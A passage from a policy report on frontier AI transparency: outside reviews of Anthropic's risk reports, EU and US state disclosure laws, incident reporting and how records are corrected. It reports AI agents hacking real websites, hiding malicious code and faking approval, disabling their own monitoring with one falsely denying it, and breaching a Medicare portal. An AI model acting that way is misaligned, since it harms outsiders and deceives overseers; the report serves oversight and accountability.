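In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR later examined the same part of the report, working only from the company's internal version. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Such a review can show whether the public version leaves out anything important that is in the internal one, but it is much less likely to reveal what is missing from both.

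### Proposals for stronger terms

To find such omissions, reviewers need access to the company as well as its report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, usually in their offices, with access similar to employees'. The evaluators could read logs, examine monitoring systems and talk to staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

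There have been two trials at AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. They could not question the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

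The first trial is direct evidence that an outsider working on site can find problems missing from the company's own records. The second shows that working on site is not enough if the evaluators lack access, time or staff.

Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would close several of the gaps in earlier reviews:

- Evaluators receive any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to them.
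- They publish a detailed report at least every three months, including their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed.
- The company sees the report first and can redact sensitive information under a narrow definition, but can't remove a finding because it is unflattering.
- Evaluators control the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.
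- The company publishes a response that says which recommendations it will adopt and how.

These terms would replace the general veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Companies understandably worry that an evaluator in the office may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or discover wrongdoing that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. However, employees may speak less freely if a company minder is in the room. Clear rules on publication would reduce the legal uncertainty, but if evaluators find real wrongdoing, a review that works properly will do some damage to the company's reputation.

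The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced its new approach to independent evaluators, and they did not have the access described in that approach. They expect future work to have different terms.

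## What do laws require developers to document, and who receives it?

Embedded evaluations are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own rules on redactions, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Laws in the EU and three US states now impose duties that a company can't waive. EU law requires developers to give most of the detail to a regulator and guarantees the public little information. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on documents that developers publish, which can be short.

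### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to the businesses that build on their models. Many free and open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose "systemic risk". Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce that risk.

A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

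The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to document older models.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter comes with a fill-in form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each item show who the information is for: the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), national authorities, or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. For several items, the AI Office gets a more exact figure than the other two groups.

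| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Proof of the model's identity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
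| Main steps of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream companies receive their items without having to ask. The AI Office must request its items, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The form recommends lengths for many answers, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on its training.

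The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to document the information listed in its Model Documentation Form, but they don't have to use the form itself. They must keep each version of the documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. The chapter also encourages them to consider publishing some of the information.

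The form shows that a regulator can specify fields, levels of precision and readers in a few pages, but it has no field for a safety evaluation. A business that built on Model A would learn roughly how big the model is and what its developer intends it for, but not its 62% score on the troubleshooting test. The business could request more information if it needed it to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer would normally have 14 days to reply, and could still protect its trade secrets.

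### The Safety and Security Model Report

For models with systemic risk, the safety evidence goes into a separate Model Report. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), it covers:

- what the model is and how people use it, including the developer's own use of it to build, oversee or evaluate models
- how the developer intends the model to behave
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that justification
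- how the developer identified and analysed the risks, and what it did to reduce them
- outside evaluators' reports and the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or a justification for using none
- developments that could change the risks more broadly, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning is harder to follow.

Some developers already publish a description of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes the Code as formalising this practice. The report resembles a safety case because it justifies accepting the risks.

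The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It receives an unredacted version unless national security law requires redactions, so a developer can't withhold passages as trade secrets. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least 10 years and provide it on request.

A developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report without delay, containing the broader developments and its justification for accepting the risks. The full results may therefore arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model, which is late for a regulator that wants to check the justification.

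The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories don't have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model.

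### California's SB 53

The three state laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The laws don't cover a model just below the computing threshold, even if tests show it is dangerous.

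*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. If Anthropic rewords a threshold again and the change is material, the law will require it to explain why.

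Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only seven basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, none of which are about safety. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that includes the required information is sufficient.

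Suppose Model A were a frontier model and its developer had revenue of $800 million. The developer might comply by writing: "We tested for biological risks, could not rule out substantial help to novices, and applied stronger safeguards. No outside evaluators took part." The law doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the 62%, the confidence interval or the number of questions. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing the reassuring 31% from the earlier test but omitting the 46% for the version without refusal training could break this rule.

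The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. Two companies could make the same upgrade and differ on whether they must publish a new report.

The developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This duty is firmer than Anthropic's own policy, under which the company only aims to explain each redaction.

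Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of California's wording but gives the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more power:

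- The framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail".
- The office has to agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement with details of their owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years.
- The office can make rules that require additional reports or publications.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish or file a required document, making a misleading statement about risk, and not following the company's own framework.

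Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028.

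The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report covers its methods, the information it reviewed, its conflicts of interest, the developer's internal controls, and any material departures from the law. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other.

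The audit covers compliance, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. But the section of the law that the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about risk. To check for these properly, an auditor would have to compare the published claims with the underlying evidence, as METR did for Anthropic.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and they can request access only to a version "with redactions". The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can read an unredacted Model Report.

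Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be in a "machine-readable format", to make the claims easier to verify. The law doesn't define the term or name a schema, so a developer might argue that a web page qualifies, even though a program would have trouble finding the line that rules out a risk.

### Who receives what

| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
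| EU: model documentation | Downstream companies; AI Office and national authorities on request | Ready when the model goes on the market; extra requests from companies normally answered within 14 days | Confidential, though the Code encourages publication |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Not public |
| EU: Model Report summary | Public | None specified | Public, but only where necessary |
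| States: safety framework | Public | California: in force. New York: January 2027. Illinois: January 2028 | Public, with redactions |
| States: transparency report | Public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public, with redactions |
| States: internal-use summary | State agency | Every three months or on another schedule | Confidential |
| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement | State agency | From January 2027; renewed at least every two years in New York and yearly in Illinois | New York publishes a list of filers |
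| Illinois: audit report | Public, state agency and attorney general | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Public, with redactions |

The state agencies and the AI Office also receive reports of serious incidents, on much shorter deadlines.

### One report on internal use

Developers usually use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The paper proposes a single risk report that a company could use for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code.

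The report covers two sources of danger, one of which is insiders who misuse the model. For each source, it gives indicators for three risk factors, all of which must be present for harm to occur. The developer then argues that the model is safe to use internally. Most of the report could be published in summary, but the indicators about insiders would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

Maheshwari and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would fix a weakness in quarterly filing. If a company files every 13 weeks and starts using a model internally at a random time, six weeks before releasing it, the chance that the regulator would receive no summary until after the release is (13 − 6) ÷ 13, or 54%.

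Combining the reports would save work, but a shared template can't remove the differences between the laws. The state laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a model carried out 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. The EU Code doesn't limit developers to a fixed list. It requires them to list possible risks and work out which are systemic, so the same frauds might belong in the EU version of the report.

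Different deadlines are another obstacle. The states require regular summaries whether or not the company sells the model. The EU deadline for a Model Report depends on when the model goes on the market, so there is no deadline for a model the company doesn't put on the market.

The EU also requires more argument than the states do. It requires developers to justify accepting the risk, whereas the state laws require only a summary of "any assessment". Maheshwari and colleagues therefore make the state laws sound more demanding than they are when they describe all three regimes as requiring reports on safeguards and remaining risks. A company could write all its documents to the EU standard, but it may not want to give the states that much detail. New York's office can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion.

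A shared core report with a short annex for each law is therefore more realistic than the same report for every law. The core would describe the model, its internal uses, the tests and the safeguards. Each annex would list the risks that meet that law's definition and what has changed since the last filing.

### What developers can safely disclose about internal use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. They propose questions in four categories:

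- **Capabilities:** How does the internal model differ from the public ones? How does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the company's internal computing for running models does it use?
- **Usage:** What tasks does it do, and for how long does it work without human direction? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors?
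- **Governance:** Which uses does the company prohibit, who has access, and what happens when the model behaves in a worrying way?

They define a model as internal if it does work such as writing training code or running evaluations, even if customers can also use it. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that helps train its successor.

Each answer could also cause harm. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push competitors to speed up their own research. Precise details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the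 public after a short delay.

Some companies already publish this kind of information. OpenAI disclosed that researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic reported that staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. These examples show that a company can publish a useful summary without giving away its methods, but both make the product look good, so they aren't evidence that companies will publish unflattering summaries.

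The objection that disclosure could harm a company's reputation is the hardest to answer. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may find a company's practices worrying even if the public sees only a summary. They reply that finding problems early is in the company's interest. That may be true over several years, but a company about to release a model may care more about avoiding a delay. The objection applies, for example, to the question about human review of changes to the training process. The answer could be a single percentage that reveals little to competitors, so a company would find it hard to justify withholding it on commercial grounds.

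### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and relies on government to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider it a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. In the year after SB 53 passed, previously hypothetical risks became documented problems, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

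A year later, they still treat some basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. So the state must receive documents but doesn't yet have all it needs to check them.

Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and several contributors have rare expertise, but the moves are still relevant when weighing its advice on how strict the state should be.

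The public can check whether a transparency report was on a company's website on release day, but not whether the company filed its internal-use summaries or how thorough they were. Starting in January 2027, California must publish anonymised annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, but the law doesn't require one on these summaries. The office that receives the summaries could publish how many it received and how many were late without revealing anything sensitive.

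### Should the law prescribe a format?

In SB 53, California declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but it lets developers comply with any system card that covers the required topics. New York's law has almost the same declaration and the same allowance. Companies must therefore report, but their reports needn't be comparable. For example, neither law would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to describe their virus-shell tests in the same way.

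Leaving the format to developers can also reward vagueness. Suppose Model A's developer promised in its framework to get outside review for any model that scored above 40% on the troubleshooting test. If it skipped the review, New York could seek a fine of up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised only to "take appropriate steps" would be much harder to penalise. Stelling and colleagues had already found a lot of vague wording in company frameworks. Laws that enforce a company's own promises give it another reason to promise little. Required fields would reduce this advantage, because every company would have to give the same details.

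The main argument against a prescribed format is that it could become outdated. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. For example, a law that had made the Virology Capabilities Test compulsory would already be out of date. ISED also warned that companies might game a fixed form.

These are strong arguments against writing particular tests or thresholds into law, but weaker ones against requiring basic facts about whichever tests a developer chooses. The model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions, the uncertainty, and the date the developer set its rule-out line will matter for almost any benchmark. The EU's documentation form already takes this approach for technical facts, specifying the fields and the precision but not the answers. The developer's argument that its model is safe should stay in free text, because a fixed form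 could leave out the objection that matters most for a new kind of model.

New York could try this without a new law, because its office can already add reporting requirements by rule. It could start by requiring a one-page table of test details with each transparency report. If the table were machine-readable, developers could also use it to help meet the Illinois requirement.

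## How is a record kept current and corrected?

A table of test details filed on release day describes the model, its safeguards and its customers as they were that day. Any of them can change while the document stays the same. For Model A, each of these changes would undermine a different entry:

| What changes | Example (all details invented) | Entry in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An upgrade reads photographs of laboratory equipment much better | The point that novices may still fail at hands-on work |
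| Safeguard | The developer relaxes a filter that blocked biology teachers | The estimate that safeguards stop half the groups |
| Elicitation | Researchers find better prompts for the simulated attacks | The "ruled out" verdict on cyberattacks |
| Use | A business lets the model delete files | The risk register, if it has no row for lost data |
| Incident | A working jailbreak spreads online | The claim that the filters hold |

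Better prompts are easy to overlook as a reason to update a record, because the model itself hasn't changed. Model A broke into 3 of 40 simulated networks. If new prompts doubled that to 6, the success rate would be 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 29%, which extends above the 25% rule-out line, so the verdict would become "not ruled out". In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering, but it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

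### Release documents and periodic reports

A model report gives readers new evidence when a model goes on sale, but a model that is used only inside the company may never get one. The August 2026 risk report disclosed Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release and had not put through its full set of pre-release tests. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. CoBench measures how many past research problems at Anthropic a model can diagnose, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

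A periodic report can also correct the record for several models at once. In some training runs, Anthropic had accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to the process that assigns rewards. METR had asked about this kind of training pressure in 2025. The August report estimated the share of training episodes affected for six named models, which ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such exposures.

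The weakness of a periodic report is that its evidence ages until the next one appears. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, so the evidence can be about seven months old by the time it is updated. A shorter interval would keep the evidence more current but could lead to rushed tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, said the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months.

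Between reports, Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis in two situations:

- The company publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days start when the company makes this judgement, not when staff start using the model. Neither rule applies to a failed safeguard, an incident or an error in an earlier report. Anthropic promises to track noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but generally reports them in the next risk report.

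The EU's Code of Practice requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. This could happen because of new capabilities, new uses, a serious incident or near miss, or better test methods. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the report update before the changed version goes on the market.

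The company must also send the AI Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model. Every update needs a version number, a date and a change log that explains what changed and why. These rules would cover more than Anthropic's, but the public may never see the updates.

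### Versions and expiry dates

Outside reviews need versions too. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's planned changes. METR recommends the original and says it will publish an update if the final changes affect its opinions. With only one version, readers couldn't tell which criticisms Anthropic had since addressed.

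A good change log keeps the old wording so that readers can compare results with the original promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's former safety goals. One goal, from February 2026, was to develop by January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty. The archive gives the goal's original text, its target date, and the dates when Anthropic completed it (6 October) and removed it from the current list (19 October).

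A developer can also state when a conclusion stops applying. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report ends with the conditions under which its analysis would cover a future model. Staufer and colleagues found no such statement in any of the reports they checked.

An update trigger works only if someone notices the change, so a record also needs expiry dates. Model A's developer could set the "ruled out" verdict on cyberattacks to expire after six months. The entry would then read "expired" until someone repeated the test or explained why the old result still held. This would sometimes waste effort on a model that hadn't changed, but a verdict that nobody had reviewed would no longer look current.

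### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August report shows that a developer can release a new model within one reporting period. The company published the report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. The report therefore did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date.

The rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low" because of events that mostly came to light after that date:

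| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests |
| 15 July | Coverage date |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a similar failure |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own test transcripts |
| 25–28 July | The UK AI Security Institute runs a test in which models attack real targets |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report |

A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar gives the dates of the company's incidents and review. The first incident went undetected for about three months. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in Anthropic's tests, and the three incidents involved hacking real websites.

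ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity findings, identifies the British test as the main reason for the higher rating. The institute had removed the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change.

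Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report. It raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty, although its own arguments still pointed to "very low". Claude's review of the draft revealed that senior people at the company had argued for and against the change. Under Anthropic's policy, a report may include information from after the coverage date but doesn't have to cover all of it. If the company had ignored everything after 15 July, it would probably have published "very low" in August while investigating evidence against that rating.

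Readers can see the direction of the change and the reason for it, but its size is hard to tell. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and would have been inclined to choose "medium".

### The eleven-month gap

The other correction concerned the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking or logging suspicious messages, so nobody reviewed them. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic believes someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

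The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report. In that report, the company did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk and rated the risk "very low". In August it changed its assessment of the February risk to "low".

The Next Web reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the messages for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses.

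This is fairly reassuring about the 62 conversations, which staff read in full, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teaming group. Finding no misuse in 30 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 11%, or about 40 of the 378. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

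Besides correcting the February report, the company should check its other model reports from those eleven months, because any that relied on the filters to cover all outside users had the same error. The gap closed in April, but the public read about it only in August because a broken filter doesn't trigger an extra analysis.

Further corrections may follow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July, the coverage date, had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had judged that they had not. The review came 113 days after the coverage date, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. The disagreement is still relevant because in September Anthropic also judged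 that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

### From incidents back to the record

The European Commission published a template in November 2025 for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. Under the Code, a report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the cause and the company's response. The list doesn't include the earlier safety claims that the incident contradicts. A developer should add them, because they show which parts of the Model Report to update.

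The first EU report is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule lets a company report an incident quickly, even before it knows the cause.

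California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Anthropic's filter gap probably wouldn't qualify because the company found no harm, even though the gap led to a change in a published risk rating.

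These deadlines also don't limit how long detection can take, so a company that takes eleven months to discover a fault can still report it on time. The record should therefore give the dates when an incident began, when the company discovered it and when it told each group of people.

OpenAI's disclosures show why the last date matters. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

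The warning came at least two months after the breach. The state AI laws might not have shortened this delay, because their incident reports go to state officials, not to the organisation whose system an agent has entered. A safety record should list affected outsiders separately from regulators.

Some incidents undermine the evidence for other claims. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. After such an incident, the developer should recheck every claim that relies on the monitoring having found nothing.

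The record should also state what the developer can't establish. At Anthropic, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

A record can also go out of date when a developer fixes a problem it describes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. Parts of the August report's description of that monitoring are therefore out of date, and readers who don't see the later post will underestimate the current safeguards.

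### Model A's correction

Suppose Model A's developer discovers a gap like Anthropic's. The estimate in BIO-01 assumed that the safeguards stop half the groups, but the developer now thinks the safeguards stopped only 30% of them during the gap. The 0.04 extra attacks a year without safeguards therefore fall only to 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028, or one every 36 years.

| Field | Correction (all details invented) |
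|---|---|
| Corrects | Risk register version 1.2, entry BIO-01, published 3 February |
| Old claim | Content filters cover all customers; one extra attack every 50 years |
| New evidence | A faulty setting turned the filters off for 40 business customers |
| Dates | Began 10 January; discovered and fixed 28 April |
| How found | An engineer noticed it while investigating a complaint |
| Corrected claim | One extra attack every 36 years while the gap was open |
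| Conclusions that change | BIO-01 after safeguards; the model report's statement that filters cover all customers |
| Conclusions that stand | "Not ruled out" for biological weapons, because the testers had turned the filters off anyway |
| Still unknown | Whether anyone misused the gap; six weeks of logs are missing |
| Who was told | Release committee, 29 April; regulator, 1 May; affected customers and the outside reviewer, 4 May; public, 12 May |
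| Old version | Still online, with a link to this correction |

The developer can fill in the two rows on conclusions quickly only if its record already links each claim to its evidence. Otherwise, someone has to reread every document and guess which statements assumed that the filters were on. The outside reviewer is on the list because the reviewer's attestation may rely on the old claim and would then need correcting too.

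A developer that looks hard for faults will publish more corrections than one that doesn't. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed filters. A customer who only counted corrections might conclude that Anthropic was the most careless company. The "how found" row is better evidence, because a fault found in a planned check reflects better on a developer than one found through a complaint.

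## How complete are published records, and do reporting standards improve them?

Even the most detailed model reports leave out a lot. Reed and colleagues measured how much by checking three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They picked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or had no report for their main model.

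### The STREAM audit

Two of the three auditors graded most tests separately, noting the passages behind each grade. All three then settled any disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Because time was short, only one auditor made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three reviewed it afterwards.

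| Report | Published | Best-documented tests | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. These are each report's best results, but on a set of long-form questions about biological risk, the o3 report met only 8 of 22 criteria.

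A company that copied the best example of each item from the three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. Much of the improvement would have been easy. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human experts' scores.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, even partly. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, so Reed and colleagues suggest an outside attestation instead. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out a sample question, because OpenAI had already published redacted ones in a 2024 study of biological threats. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark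 but didn't explain which combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

All three auditors helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports they audited. The audit therefore measures how far the companies were from the auditors' own idea of good reporting before they could follow the standard. Finding out whether STREAM has changed anything would require repeating the audit on 2026 reports, and nobody seems to have published a repeat. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. Individual examples from September 2026 are mixed. OpenAI explained a flaw that had made one of its protein tests useless, while Anthropic gave its scores on the Dyno virus-shell test only in a chart.

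### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader measure seems to show that reporting got much worse in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model. Most of these have little to do with safety tests and cover topics such as training data, water use and customers. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

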